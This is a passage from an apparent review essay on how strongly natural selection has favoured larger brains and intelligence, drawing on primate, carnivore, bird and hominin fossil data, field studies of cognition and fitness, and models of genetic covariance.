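Primates provide the best evidence of a driven trend. *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution* (Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues, 2010) used 37 living and 23 extinct species to compare a model in which traits wander at random with one in which they tend to move in a particular direction. The directional model fitted better for absolute and relative brain mass but not for body mass, so larger brains were not simply a by-product of larger bodies.

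Primates also pass both tests for a driven trend. The minimum rose, since the estimated common ancestor of living primates had a smaller brain for its size than any primate alive today. Decreases were also rare, with relative brain mass falling on only 3 of the 70 branches in the tree and absolute brain mass on 10, whereas body mass fell on almost half. These counts are not fully independent evidence, because the researchers estimated the ancestors' brains with a model that already included an upward trend. But Venditti and colleagues got a similar result with a different method and many more species. They found that brain mass rose on over 80% of primate branches and body mass on fewer than 65%.

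The trend was nevertheless slow. Montgomery and colleagues give the average growth in brain mass as 2.5% per million years, but their figures are base-10 logarithms, so the correct value is about 6%. (For example, they list the change on the human branch as 0.594, which corresponds to a rise from 339 to 1,330 grams.) At 6% per million years, brain mass doubles in about 12 million years. The response equation gave a doubling time of about 740 generations for a selection gradient of 0.1. If primate generations averaged five years, a steady gradient of about 0.00003 would have produced the observed trend.

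Selection probably favoured larger brains fairly strongly for short periods, rather than weakly and constantly. Between these were much longer periods in which brain size stayed the same or fell slightly. Either way, even the clearest upward trend outside our own lineage involved little net selection per generation.

The genetic evidence for selection on primate brains is mixed. Several studies have linked changes in genes that affect brain growth to brain size across primates. But DeCasien, Trujillo and colleagues (2022), in *Equivocal evidence for a link between megalencephaly-related genes and primate brain size*, looked at 16 genes associated with abnormally large brains in humans and found no reliable link to primate brain size. Selection may have acted on other genes, or on when and where these genes are active, which their method would have missed.

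### Bursts in carnivores

Among land carnivores, relative brain size has evolved at different rates in different branches. Michaud and colleagues measured skulls from 158 species, added published data for 16 more, and looked for places in the family tree where the rate changed. They found that it sped up twice, at the base of the dog family and within the weasel family, in a branch that includes martens, otters and badgers. They also found that it slowed in the branch that contains mongooses, hyenas and the carnivores of Madagascar.

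These results were tested by repeating the analysis on randomly altered versions of the family tree. The two accelerations appeared in 76% and 81% of these trees, but the slowdown appeared in only 23%, so it may not be real.

These findings are compatible with an overall upward trend in carnivores, since a few bursts can account for much of the change. They also suggest that the conditions favouring larger brains were local. Dogs, bears, raccoons, hyenas and cats all have larger brains than their body size predicts, whereas mongooses, skunks and civets have smaller ones.

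### Brains that shrank

Whether a lineage counts as having evolved a larger brain can depend on whether brain size is measured in absolute terms or relative to the body. Marmosets and mouse lemurs both evolved from larger ancestors with larger brains, and the estimates of Montgomery and colleagues imply that mouse lemurs lost nearly half of their brain mass. But their bodies shrank even more, so their relative brain size increased.

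Most of the decreases in relative brain mass that the team found in primates happened because the body grew faster than the brain. This may explain why gorillas have fairly small brains for their size.

Other researchers have reported smaller brains in some bats, birds, elephants, hippos and relatives of cattle. Isolation on islands, where large mammals often evolve smaller bodies, accounts for only some of these cases. One population of Bornean orang-utans has a smaller braincase than other orang-utans. One proposed explanation is that frequent food shortages selected for a brain that used less energy.

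### What the fossils add

Methods that rely on living species can miss much of what happened to extinct ones. For example, leaving fossils out of one of the primate models raised the estimated brain mass of the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees from 426 to 569 grams, because the very large human brain had more influence on the result.

Fossils also changed scientists' understanding of how mammal brains evolved after the extinction of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. A large earlier study had inferred that relative brain size increased after the extinction, but its data included no fossils from the period immediately afterward. In *Brawn before brains in placental mammals after the end-Cretaceous extinction*, Bertrand, Shelley and colleagues (2022) used computed tomography to measure the braincases of fossil mammals. They combined 34 new scans, half of them of fossils from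 the first ten million years after the extinction, with scans from earlier studies.

In those ten million years, known as the Paleocene, relative brain size fell. Brains grew, but bodies grew faster as mammals moved into niches the dinosaurs had left empty. This happened independently in several groups that later died out, including the pantodonts, which were early plant-eaters. The extra brain tissue was probably mostly in regions that control a larger body, since the parts devoted to smell and eye movement did not expand relative to the rest.

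This fits poorly with the cognitive buffer hypothesis, since larger brains should help animals survive in unfamiliar conditions like those after an asteroid impact. The University of Edinburgh's *Mammals put brawn before brains after dinosaurs died out* (2022) suggests that large brains would probably have made survival harder at the time unless an animal needed them to get food. That explanation is consistent with the energy needs of brains, but the fossils only show that mammals flourished without larger brains relative to their body size.

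In the next epoch, the Eocene (56 to 34 million years ago), relative brain size rose independently in at least five groups: primates, rodents, carnivores, odd-toed hoofed mammals such as horses, and even-toed hoofed mammals together with whales. The neocortex, the outer layer of the brain that combines information from the senses, grew particularly large, as did a region that helps control eye movements. Meat-eaters and omnivores had no larger brains for their body size than plant-eaters in the Paleocene, but they did in the Eocene. Bertrand and colleagues attribute the increase in brain size to fiercer competition as habitats filled up.

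These results are consistent with the absence of a trend in living hoofed mammals and whales, because a lineage can evolve a larger brain early and then keep it at about the same relative size for 40 million years. Its living members would all have inherited the early increase, so comparing them would reveal no continuing trend. The Eocene fossils therefore show that more groups were once under selection for larger brains, or for something that required them, than we would infer from living species alone.

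Average brain size can also rise when small-brained species die out, even if no population evolves a larger brain. *Small brains predisposed Late Quaternary mammals to extinction* compares 291 living mammal species with 50 that disappeared during the last ice age or since. The survivors' braincases were 83% larger than those of extinct species of similar body size. The difference fell to 14% after accounting for how closely the species are related, largely because whole groups of related species shared both small brains and a high risk of extinction. Michaud and colleagues, however, found no link between relative brain size and how quickly carnivore lineages split into new species.

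### Separate routes to a large brain

Some of the most striking increases in brain size occurred far from our own lineage. The last common ancestor of crows and humans lived about 300 million years ago. *Tempo and Pattern of Avian Brain Size Evolution* (Ksepka, Balanoff and colleagues, 2020) studied more than 2,000 birds and other dinosaurs and found that early birds had about the same relative brain size as the dinosaurs closest to them. Major changes came after the extinction 66 million years ago, and parrots and crows ended up with the largest brains for their size.

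Crows and their relatives evolved larger bodies and larger brains together, with brain size increasing faster than body size, as it did in human ancestors. Parrots mainly evolved smaller bodies while keeping much of their brain size. Selection for a smaller body could produce the parrots' pattern without any selection for a larger brain. But a smaller bird has less energy to supply a large brain, so something must have stopped the brain from shrinking in proportion to the body.

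Whales evolved from land mammals. *The pattern of brain-size change in the early evolution of cetaceans* reports that their relative brain size rose during the Eocene. Most reconstructions of this rise depend on only five or six specimens, and two of the earliest whale families have no brain data at all. The paper concludes that it is too early to test the proposed causes. Toothed whales, which include dolphins and sperm whales, later evolved some of the largest brains on Earth.

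The elephant lineage separated from ours about 100 million years ago. Elephants' wider group shows no general trend towards larger brains, and most of the increase seems to have happened on the elephants' own branch. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review which argues that elephants' tool use, sense of number and ability to recognise themselves in a mirror put them on a level with the great apes.

Among the lineages that evolved larger brains, octopuses are the most distantly related to humans. Their last common ancestor with humans lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. It was also an ancestor of nematodes and earthworms. Octopuses now have more nervous tissue for their size than fish or reptiles do, and they can remember, signal visually and use tools.

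Larger brains evolved independently in every major branch of the primates, including the great apes, lemurs and the monkeys of Central and South America. In the evolutionary tree that Montgomery and colleagues studied, the two largest increases in relative brain mass were in the tarsier and the aye-aye. Neither is known for great intelligence. The aye-aye, a nocturnal lemur that digs insect larvae out of wood, owes part of its large brain to an unusually well-developed sense of smell.

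The number of lineages that evolved larger brains depends on the threshold. If every primate branch counts, brains grew relative to bodies dozens of times. Around half a dozen groups developed both large brains and the flexible behaviour people usually mean by intelligence. Nearly all of these gains occurred in vertebrates, with the most impressive in mammals and birds, which together have well under 1% of the world's neurons.

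### Food or company?

There are two main explanations of why larger brains were an advantage in some lineages. According to the social brain hypothesis, the hardest problems many animals face come from other members of their group. An animal has to remember who is allied with whom, keep up relationships and avoid being deceived. In ecological hypotheses, finding food is the harder problem, particularly when it is scattered over a large area, ripens at different times or has to be extracted from a shell or a tree trunk.

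The social hypothesis was more influential for many years, partly because primates that live in larger groups tend to have larger brains. More recent studies have favoured food as the explanation. Chambers, Heldstab and O'Hara (2021), in *Why big brains?*, compared the two hypotheses in 83 primate and 85 carnivore species. They tested statistical models based on social traits such as group size, ecological traits such as diet and home range, or both, to see which best predicted brain size without unnecessary variables. In primates, diet was the most consistent predictor, though social traits also had some support. In carnivores, home range predicted brain size but social traits did not.

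Michaud and colleagues also tested social group size and social complexity in carnivores, and neither appeared in their best model for the whole order. Most bears and members of the weasel family live alone, yet their brains expanded about as much as those of the highly social dogs. Tarsiers and aye-ayes are no more sociable than their close relatives. Social life may have driven brain growth in some primates, but it is not a general explanation.

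The ecological results also have problems. Even the best carnivore model left most of the variation in relative brain size unexplained, and the results differed between groups. Warmer climates were associated with smaller brains in the half of the order that includes cats and mongooses, but with larger brains in the weasel family. Some of these comparisons involved fewer than 30 species, and with 13 possible predictors, a few associations are likely to turn up by chance.

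The measurements are crude as well. Measured by group size, a herd of strangers counts as more socially demanding than a small troop with intricate alliances. Both studies also corrected for body size by fitting a straight line. If the true relationship is a curve, some of the apparent effect of diet or home range could be an effect of body size, because large animals differ from small ones in both. Baker and colleagues warn that some reported correlates of relative brain size may be artefacts of this kind.

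Better data would not remove the main difficulty, which is that a correlation across living species does not show what caused what. Animals with large home ranges may have needed better memories, or animals with better memories may have been able to use larger ranges. Fruit is patchy and seasonal, so selection may have favoured larger brains in fruit-eating monkeys because they helped the monkeys remember where and when each tree ripens. But fruit is also richer in energy than leaves, so the diet may only have made a large brain easier to sustain, and the selection could have been for sharper vision or more skilful hands. Both explanations predict the same correlation between fruit-eating and brain size.

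## How strong was selection on brains where it can be measured?

Biologists can test whether larger brains lead animals to leave more offspring by measuring the brains or learning ability of many individuals in a single population and counting each one's offspring. This is a more direct test than comparing species, which cannot show whether larger brains were the cause. It requires years of records, or decades for long-lived animals, so few populations are suitable.

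### Skulls from two islands

The rhesus macaques on Cayo Santiago, an island off Puerto Rico, descend from animals brought from India in 1938. Researchers have monitored the colony continuously since 1956 and have collected its skeletons since the 1970s. Colby and colleagues measured the braincase volume of 542 skulls by filling them with glass beads. Using the colony's family tree, they estimated the heritability of braincase volume, the share of its variation that is genetic, at 0.66, with a plausible range of 0.44 to 0.82.

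Brain volumes varied by only about 7% around the average for each sex. Combined with the heritability, this gives an evolvability of about 0.34%, roughly a third of the value used in the earlier examples. Selection could therefore enlarge these brains, but only about a third as fast as in those examples.

The team found no link between braincase volume and lifespan or number of offspring. But lifetime reproduction was known for only 177 females and 34 males, so the test was much less sensitive than the total of 542 skulls might suggest. For females, the estimated selection gradient was 0.007 per millilitre, with a standard error of the same size. The average female's braincase holds 91 millilitres, so the mean-standardised gradient was about 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.6 to 1.9. Body size did predict how many offspring a female raised, and controlling for it lowers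 the estimate to about 0.3, with an equally wide interval.

With errors this large, the true gradient would have to be about 1.8, stronger than selection on fitness itself, for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting selection. Detecting a gradient of 0.1 as reliably would take about 57,000 females. The data on the 34 males are almost uninformative.

The island's macaques also have unlimited food and water, so they gain little from being clever at finding food and lose little by feeding a larger brain. Colby and colleagues suggest that brain size may already be close to its optimum, where the selection gradient would be zero.

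Research on wild red deer on the Scottish island of Rum found a different result. In *Endocranial volume is heritable and is associated with longevity and fitness*, Logan, Kruuk and colleagues (2016) measured the skulls of 1,314 deer that observers had followed throughout their lives. The heritability of braincase volume was 63%, and 79% among adults alone. Females with larger braincases for their body size lived longer and had more offspring that survived their first year. They did not give birth more often, so the advantage probably came from living longer. In males, braincase volume had no detectable link to lifespan or breeding success.

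Females lived about 0.2% longer for each additional millilitre of braincase volume. A female whose braincase was one standard deviation (about 25 millilitres) larger than average for her body size lived about 5% longer. If the average female's braincase holds about a third of a litre, the gradient for lifespan is about 0.7, with a standard error of 0.3. The equivalent figure for female macaques is about 0.1, with a standard error of nearly 0.5. The two results are therefore compatible, even though only one study found a link.

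The deer result may also overstate the benefit of a larger brain. Deer that were heavier at birth had larger braincases for their size. A well-nourished calf might grow a larger brain and also live longer because it is healthier, even if its brain size has no effect on survival.

Long-term trends in brain size give another reason to doubt that selection this strong lasts. Suppose the gradient for offspring was also 0.7 in females and zero in males, an average of 0.35. With the genetic variation that Logan and colleagues found, deer brains would double in size in about 500 generations. Yet even-toed hoofed mammals, the group that includes deer, show no general trend towards larger brains. Either the true gradient is much smaller or selection has often favoured smaller brains.

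### Do better learners live longer?

Because braincase volume is only a proxy for intelligence, other biologists have tested animals' learning and memory and then recorded how they fared. Food-storing birds are the best-known case. Mountain chickadees, small birds of western North America, hide tens of thousands of food items when food is plentiful and have to find them in winter. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?* explains that early research compared species that store food with species that don't, but the results were inconclusive because species differ in many ways besides memory. Comparing individual chickadees avoids much of this problem.

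Welklin, Sonnenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Spatial cognitive ability is associated with longevity in food-caching chickadees*, tested the spatial abilities of 227 wild mountain chickadees and found that the better learners lived longer. A male's memory may also affect how many young he has. *What's in a mate?* describes earlier findings that females lay more eggs when breeding conditions are good and their mate has better spatial abilities. Food-caching chickadees are close to the best case for selection on cognition, since a bird that forgets where it put its food may starve.

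In other species the pattern is more complicated. Fichtel, Henke-von der Malsburg and Kappeler gave 198 wild grey mouse lemurs four cognitive tests and two personality tests (*Cognitive performance is linked to fitness in a wild primate*, 2023). Lemurs that did better on the cognitive tests survived longer, but so did heavier lemurs and more exploratory ones. Exploratory lemurs tended to do worse on the cognitive tests. So a lemur could live longer in at least two ways, by gathering accurate information or by exploring boldly, and selection for one would have worked against the other.

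*Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice* (Rochais, Schradin and Pillay, 2023) found that mice that were better at solving problems and at holding back an impulsive response survived longer. But a composite measure of general intelligence did not explain survival among the 143 mice. Selection in this population seems to have favoured particular skills.

Problem-solving ability can bring a real benefit and still be under almost no net selection, as a study of great tits shows. In 2012, Ella Cole and colleagues reported on 468 wild birds that they had briefly held in captivity and given a problem to solve. Females that solved it went on to lay more eggs than those that did not. But birds that solved the problem also deserted their nests more often, which largely cancelled the advantage.

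The broadest evidence comes from *How does cognition determine an individual's fitness?* (Madden, Ellis and colleagues, 2025), which reviews 45 studies covering 26 species. These studies tested 211 relationships between a measure of cognition and a measure of survival or reproduction. Of these, 149 (71%) were not statistically significant. Among the 62 that were, better cognitive performance went with higher fitness in 48 and lower fitness in 14.

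Chance alone would produce about ten significant results in 211 tests, roughly five in each direction. There are far more positive results than that, so cleverer animals probably have higher fitness in at least some populations. But the effect is likely to be smaller or less common than the count suggests. Larger studies were less likely to find a significant relationship, as one would expect if small studies with striking results were easier to publish. In 43 of the 62 cases the result was restricted, for example to one sex or age group. None of the researchers had registered their analysis in advance, so some may have found these restricted effects by searching their data afterwards.

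The review counts results rather than estimating an average strength of selection, because Madden and colleagues doubted that a formal meta-analysis would give robust conclusions. They found links with survival more often than links with reproduction. In their model, which adjusted for other differences between studies, the chance of a significant result was 43% for survival and 9% for reproduction. This gap may be due to how reproduction was measured, since many of the animals breed for several years and none of the studies recorded an animal's total contribution to later generations.

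Real effects are also easy to miss. *The evolutionary puzzle of cognition* points out that most of these studies last only two or three years, test few animals, and use noisy cognitive tests. A good memory might matter mainly in one harsh winter out of twenty, which a three-year study would probably miss. In social species, a few skilled animals can lead the rest to food, which weakens selection for cleverness because the others benefit without being clever.

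Biologists also know much less about the heritability of learning than of brain size. *The heritability of spatial memory and caching behaviour in a food-storing bird* (Vámos, McCallum and Shaw, 2025) notes that few researchers have studied the heritability of cognitive traits in natural populations, and that results so far are mixed.

The evidence also comes from an unrepresentative set of animals. Of the 211 relationships in the review, 153 come from birds and only eight come from invertebrates, all from a single species. For almost all the animals in the evolutionary compute estimates, nobody has measured how strongly selection acts on cognition in the wild.

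### How fast did human brains grow?

Dated skulls show how quickly brain size increased in hominins, the species on our side of the split from chimpanzees. We can't measure selection directly by counting the offspring of fossil individuals, but dividing the proportional increase in brain size per generation by its evolvability gives the selection gradient needed to produce that increase.

*Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size* (Gingerich 2022) combined 14 earlier studies into a series of 233 skulls from the past 3.2 million years. A straight line fitted to the series on a logarithmic scale shows that brain size increased by about 52% per million years, or about 0.001% per 25-year generation.

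Gingerich also estimated how much brain size changed in a typical single generation. Fossils cannot show this directly, so he compared every pair of dated samples and calculated 4,747 rates of change. The shorter the interval between samples, the faster the change appeared to be. Extending this relationship to one generation gave a rate of 0.15 standard deviations, or about 1.5% of brain volume. This is close to the typical rate that biologists measure in living populations, and more than a thousand times the long-run rate.

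Roseman and Auerbach (2026), in *Evolving a Field*, converted these rates into selection gradients by dividing them by the evolvability of human brain size, which they took to be 0.9%. For a single generation, the rate of 1.5% gives a gradient of 1.67. They describe this as strong but within the range observed in wild populations, where the average gradient for body mass and other physical traits is about 0.3.

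The published selection gradient for intervals of 40,000 generations, or about a million years, is 0.01, which appears to be ten times too high. The formula divides the proportional change per generation, 0.001%, by the evolvability, 0.9%, which gives about 0.001. The published value comes from dividing the change in standard deviations by the evolvability without first converting it to a proportion. One standard deviation is about 10% of brain volume, so skipping the conversion makes the result ten times larger.

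The short-term and long-term gradients differ so much mainly because the short-term figure does not account for direction. A 1.5% increase followed by a 1.5% decrease counts as two large changes, although brain size ends up almost where it began. If brain size changed by 1.5% in every generation, it would have had to rise in about 5,003 of every 10,000 generations and fall in the other 4,997 to produce the long-run growth.

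Some of this apparent back-and-forth probably reflects differences between individuals rather than evolution. The 233 skulls come from 98 different dates, so many of the averages are based on only one or two individuals. Two people alive today typically differ in brain volume by about 11%. If their skulls were dated 20 generations apart, the shortest interval in the data, brain size would seem to have changed by more than 0.5% per generation even if the population had not changed.

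Averaging the skulls over longer periods removes much of this noise and sharply lowers the estimated rate. Gingerich calculated the rate in four ways from the same skulls, and the table gives the gradient for each, using an evolvability of 0.009.

| Treatment of the skulls | Rate (standard deviations per generation) | Implied gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Every date kept separate | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| Averaged over 100,000-year periods | 0.009 | 0.1 |
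| Averaged over 100,000-year periods, then smoothed | 0.003 | 0.04 |
| One straight line through all skulls | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

Every row except the last gives an estimate of how much brain size changed, in either direction, extrapolated to a single generation. Only the last row describes the net growth that led to the modern human brain.

### Could chance explain the growth?

Brain size would have wandered even without selection, because genetic drift changes the average a little in every generation. To test whether drift alone could explain the growth, Roseman and Auerbach used a standard formula for how far the average is likely to wander:

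variance = evolvability × number of generations ÷ effective population size

Drift alone would make brain sizes diverge among lineages that started out the same. With an assumed evolvability of 0.009, an effective population size of 5,000 and 74,000 generations of 29 years each (about 2.1 million years), the natural logarithm of brain size would have a standard deviation of about 0.36 across many such lineages. About two-thirds of them would have brains between 31% smaller and 44% larger than at the start.

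The observed growth was 3.4 standard deviations from the amount expected under drift. A second model, in which new mutations add variation as fast as drift removes it, allows more change by chance. Under that model, the observed growth was 2.1 standard deviations from expectation, and the probability of at least that much growth was about 2%. Roseman and Auerbach conclude that drift alone is an unlikely explanation.

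These results are less decisive than they look. Being 3.4 standard deviations from expectation corresponds to brains growing to about three and a half times their original size, but they roughly doubled from early members of our genus, *Homo*, to late *Homo sapiens*. Under the first model, a doubling over 74,000 generations is only 1.9 standard deviations from expectation. We also chose to test this lineage because its brain grew so much. If 40 lineages drifted at random, the one with the most growth would typically end up about two standard deviations above the average.

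The brain's energy needs strengthen the case for selection. The drift test assumes that brain size does not affect fitness. But a larger brain that brought no benefit would still need more food, so selection should have opposed its growth.

The case for selection is weaker for other changes in the skull. Schroeder, Roseman and colleagues (2014), in *Characterizing the Evolutionary Path(s) to Early Homo*, compared measurements of the face, jaw and braincase in early *Homo* and in the australopiths, an earlier group of hominins. In most comparisons they could not rule out drift. But they had only a handful of fossils from each species, and their test rarely rejects drift with such small samples. They also measured distances between points on the bones, not brain volume.

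### Growth within species

If average hominin brain size rose only because small-brained species died out, we could infer little from the increase about selection among individuals. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, tested this possibility with 285 fossils of known brain volume. They separated changes over time within each species from differences between species, while allowing for body mass and shared ancestry.

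Relative brain size increased over time within species, and the researchers found no separate trend between earlier and later species. The increase was slow in early hominins such as *Australopithecus africanus*, faster in later ones, and fastest in Neanderthals. Many details of the fossil record are uncertain, including the age and species of some skulls. For 184 skulls, the researchers had no matching body mass and drew one at random from the range for the species. To allow for these uncertainties, they ran each model 1,000 times with different plausible values, and the main result held up.

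An earlier study by Andrew Du and colleagues reached a similar conclusion. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben-Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports that the study found 64% to 88% of the growth in hominin brains took place within lineages, depending on how many species one recognises.

Brains grew unevenly. After averaging the skulls over 100,000-year periods, Gingerich found little change from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago, growth until 1.5 million years ago, little change until 0.7 million years ago, and then growth until about 10,000 years ago. The dates dividing these phases are imprecise, and the pattern depends partly on the length of the averaging periods. With 50,000-year periods, he could not distinguish the two phases of growth from random change.

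The long pause from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago does not fit well with steady growth within each species, but the two analyses measured different things. Gingerich treated all the skulls as one series and did not adjust for body size, whereas Püschel and colleagues adjusted for body size and followed each species separately. Both found that the pace of growth varied, which is evidence against a single constant pressure for larger brains.

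*Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) also found that the growth of hominin brains relative to body size sped up over time. The best-fitting model combined this acceleration with a steady upward trend, but it fitted only slightly better than a model with acceleration alone, so the evidence for acceleration is stronger than the evidence for the trend.

Hominin brains grew, with interruptions, for about two million years, and such prolonged growth is unusual in the fossil record. Ben-Dor and Barkai cite Gene Hunt's analysis of 251 series of fossil measurements from 53 lineages. A model of change in a consistent direction was the best fit for only 5% of the series, although later, more sensitive methods raised this to 13%. Hunt suggested that directional change is either rare or usually too brief for fossils to record, lasting less than about 10,000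 years.

### An optimum that moved

Selection can be strong in a single generation, yet the net gradient over two million years was tiny. One explanation is that brain size stayed close to an optimum that slowly rose.

While an optimum stays the same, the average selection gradient is close to zero, as explained earlier for learning. If conditions change and a slightly larger brain becomes best, the population evolves to the new optimum and then stops. How fast brain size increases therefore depends on how fast the optimum moves. Roseman and Auerbach, following Du and colleagues, think brains more likely followed a moving optimum than evolved for a long time towards a distant, fixed one.

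By a rough calculation, hominin brains would have been almost exactly at such an optimum nearly all the time, even if selection for it was weak. Suppose that an individual whose brain is 10% larger or smaller than the optimum has 1% fewer offspring, and that the loss grows with the square of the distance. A net gradient of 0.001 then requires the average brain to be only 0.05% below the optimum, or half a cubic centimetre for a brain of 1,000 cubic centimetres.

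This also helps explain the pauses, which would occur whenever the optimum stopped rising, and the small brains of some later hominins. *Homo naledi* and *Homo floresiensis* still had small brains long after our own ancestors' brains had begun to grow, so a larger brain was not always an advantage, even for hominins.

It is much harder to establish why the optimum rose. Gingerich found no simple match between the phases of brain growth and changes in the environment, other animals or hominin behaviour. Roseman and Auerbach go further and argue that rates of growth cannot be used to infer the conditions that made larger brains useful. They also suspect that selection did not favour brain size itself, though they call this only an intuition.

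### How much was a larger brain worth?

A doubling of brain size over 74,000 generations is an average increase of about 0.00094% per generation. Dividing this by an evolvability of 0.9% gives the net advantage of a larger brain, a mean-standardised gradient of about 0.001. This means that, on average, an individual with a brain 10% larger than its neighbours' had about 0.01% more offspring, or one more for every 10,000. If brains grew to three and a half times their original size in the same period, the gradient would have been only about 0.002.

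This is still about 35 times the gradient of 0.00003 estimated earlier for primates as a whole. The difference is mostly because hominin brains grew about six times as fast per year, and because a human generation is about six times as long as the five years assumed for primates, which means more growth per generation.

Detecting so small an advantage in data as variable as those from Cayo Santiago would require lifetime records for more than 500 million females, which no field study could collect. The failure to find selection on brain size in a few hundred living animals therefore does not rule out selection as strong as the average that produced the human brain.

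Drift would also have hidden the trend for a long time. With an effective population size of 5,000, chance typically changes average brain size by about 0.13% in one generation, over a hundred times as much as selection did. But random changes partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of time, while the effect of steady selection grows in proportion to time. On these figures, selection would have taken about 20,000 generations, or 600,000 years, to overtake drift. Drift would matter less if selection also held brain size near an optimum.

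The average gradient combines periods when brains grew with periods when they did not. Gingerich's two growth phases lasted about 1.2 million of the 3.2 million years. If all the growth took place in those phases, the gradient during them was about 0.003, which is still very small, although selection within each phase may also have varied and reversed.

More importantly, the figure is the net effect of benefits and drawbacks that may both have been large. If a brain 10% larger led to 5% more offspring through better hunting or cooperation, and 4.99% fewer through hunger, difficult births and slower growth, the net advantage would be the same 0.01%. Hominins could therefore have relied heavily on their intelligence every day even if the net gradient was small. We can infer only that the benefits of a slightly larger brain barely exceeded the drawbacks, averaged over all those generations.

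Like any figure based on skull volume, this one leaves out improvements in the brain's wiring and includes any growth unrelated to intelligence.

### Selection in recent human populations

Gingerich's series ends with a slight fall in brain size over roughly the past 10,000 years. Genetic studies can test more directly whether selection has continued to favour traits related to cognition, but they too rely on a proxy.

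Geneticists have found many variants that are each associated with slightly more years of schooling. Adding up how many a person carries gives a score that partly predicts how long they stay in education. In 2017, Augustine Kong and colleagues studied this score in more than 100,000 Icelanders. People with higher scores had fewer children and had them later. Among Icelanders born between 1910 and 1990, the average score fell by about 0.01 standard deviations per decade.

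Over longer periods, selection seems to have acted in the opposite direction. In 2024, Ali Akbari and colleagues analysed DNA from more than 8,000 people who lived in western Eurasia during the past 14,000 years. They found that selection had favoured combinations of genetic variants now associated with more schooling and higher scores on intelligence tests.

The Icelandic decline is about 0.03 standard deviations per 30-year generation, whereas hominin brain size grew by about 0.0001 standard deviations per generation over the long run. The traits differ, but the contrast again shows that change can be much faster over a few generations than over thousands.

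The score is a poor guide to selection on intelligence. It reflects persistence, health and family background as well as cognitive ability, and it explains only a small part of the differences in people's schooling. The variants may also have had different effects before schools existed. Akbari and colleagues caution that it is unclear which traits were useful to the people who had them. In twentieth-century Iceland, the age at which people chose to have children may have mattered more than their cognitive ability.

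## Does selection for other things count towards intelligence?

Indirect selection can enlarge brains even if no animal benefits from a larger one. *Bigger Brains Led to Bigger Bodies?* (Grabowski, 2016) describes laboratory experiments in which selection for larger bodies also enlarged animals' brains, and vice versa.

Selection for other traits may also have produced prerequisites for intelligence. Our ancestors needed senses, limbs and some ability to learn before any of them could plan a hunt. A forecaster who counts only selection for intelligence may therefore leave out steps that had to come first.

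### How selection on bodies can enlarge brains

In 1979 the geneticist Russell Lande extended the response equation to several traits at once. For brain size and body size, the version described earlier in words is

change in brain size = (V_brain × β_brain) + (C × β_body)

change in body size = (C × β_brain) + (V_body × β_body)

where C is the genetic covariance between the two traits, and V and β have the same meanings as before. If we scale everything by the traits' averages, the changes are proportions, as in the single-trait version. Biologists write the general form as Δz = Gβ, where G is the G matrix.

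Suppose V_brain is 0.01, V_body is 0.04 and C is 0.01, which corresponds to a genetic correlation of 0.5. Selection favors larger bodies with a gradient of 0.1, and brain size has no effect on fitness. Bodies then grow by 0.04 × 0.1, or 0.4%, per generation, and brains grow by 0.01 × 0.1, or 0.1%. Brains would grow just as fast if selection acted directly on them with a gradient of 0.1 and did not act on bodies. We could not tell from fossil braincases alone which kind of selection had occurred.

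Fossils of the rest of the skeleton would help. After about 700 generations, the brains in this example have doubled in size, but the bodies are 16 times as heavy. Hominins show the opposite pattern in Grabowski's data, where average brain mass rises by 181%, from 462 grams in *Australopithecus afarensis* to 1,299 grams in modern humans, while body mass rises by only 48%. For selection on bodies alone to produce this, brain mass would need at least seven times as much proportional genetic variance as body mass, but body mass usually varies more.

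The covariance can also slow brain growth. In the same example, for brains to grow by 0.1% per generation while bodies stay the same size, the gradient on brain size must be 0.13, a third more than before, and the gradient on body size must be −0.03 to keep bodies from growing too.

Grabowski used the equation in reverse to work out which selection gradients would have produced the changes between five stages of hominin evolution. He estimated the variances and covariance from living humans and chimpanzees. In three of the four transitions, selection favoured larger brains but not larger bodies. Between *A. afarensis* and early *Homo erectus*, brain mass rose by almost 70% and body mass by about 30%, and selection on brains alone could account for both. When he used genetic estimates from human twins, selection acted against larger bodies in all four transitions.

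This seems to be strong evidence for direct selection on brain size, but the equation divides selection only among the traits a researcher includes. If brain size shares genes with an omitted trait that affects fitness, the equation attributes that trait's effect to the brain. Grabowski also assumed that the genetic relationship between brains and bodies stayed similar for millions of years.

### A model with no direct selection on brains

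González-Forero (2024), in *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, models a third trait, fertility, and reaches the opposite conclusion.

His model follows females from birth to age 47. It divides each female's body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. Her resting metabolism sets her energy budget, which increases with body size. Part of the budget maintains her existing tissue. A kilogram of brain uses 313 megajoules a year, about ten times as much as a kilogram of ordinary tissue. The reproductive tissue consists of mature ovarian follicles, the structures that release eggs, and uses almost nine times as much energy per kilogram as the brain. The remaining energy goes into growth, and her genes determine how much of it each tissue receives at each age.

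The brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, so adults with larger brains have more skill. Skill lets a female obtain more energy. She may face a challenge from nature on her own or with a partner, compete against another individual, or team up with a partner against another pair. Unless she faces nature on her own, the result also depends on other individuals' skills.

The model also specifies how much extra energy each additional skill brings in. If learning has strongly diminishing returns, the first skills bring in a lot and later ones hardly any. If the returns diminish only weakly, further learning remains worthwhile. González-Forero suggests that culture could make returns diminish only weakly, because a skilled individual can keep learning from knowledge others have accumulated.

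Fertility is proportional to the mass of mature follicles, and every female has the same chance of surviving from one age to the next. Fitness therefore depends directly only on follicles. The selection gradients on brain size, body size and skill are all zero by definition, and brain size can evolve only through its genetic covariance with follicles:

change in brain size ∝ sum over all ages of (covariance between brain size and follicles at that age × selection gradient on follicles at that age)

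This covariance arises during development. A mutation that directs more energy to the brain leaves a young female with fewer follicles. Later, her greater skill brings in more energy, which gives her more follicles than she would have had without the mutation. Selection on fertility is weaker at later ages, but the late gain still outweighs the early loss, so larger brains evolve.

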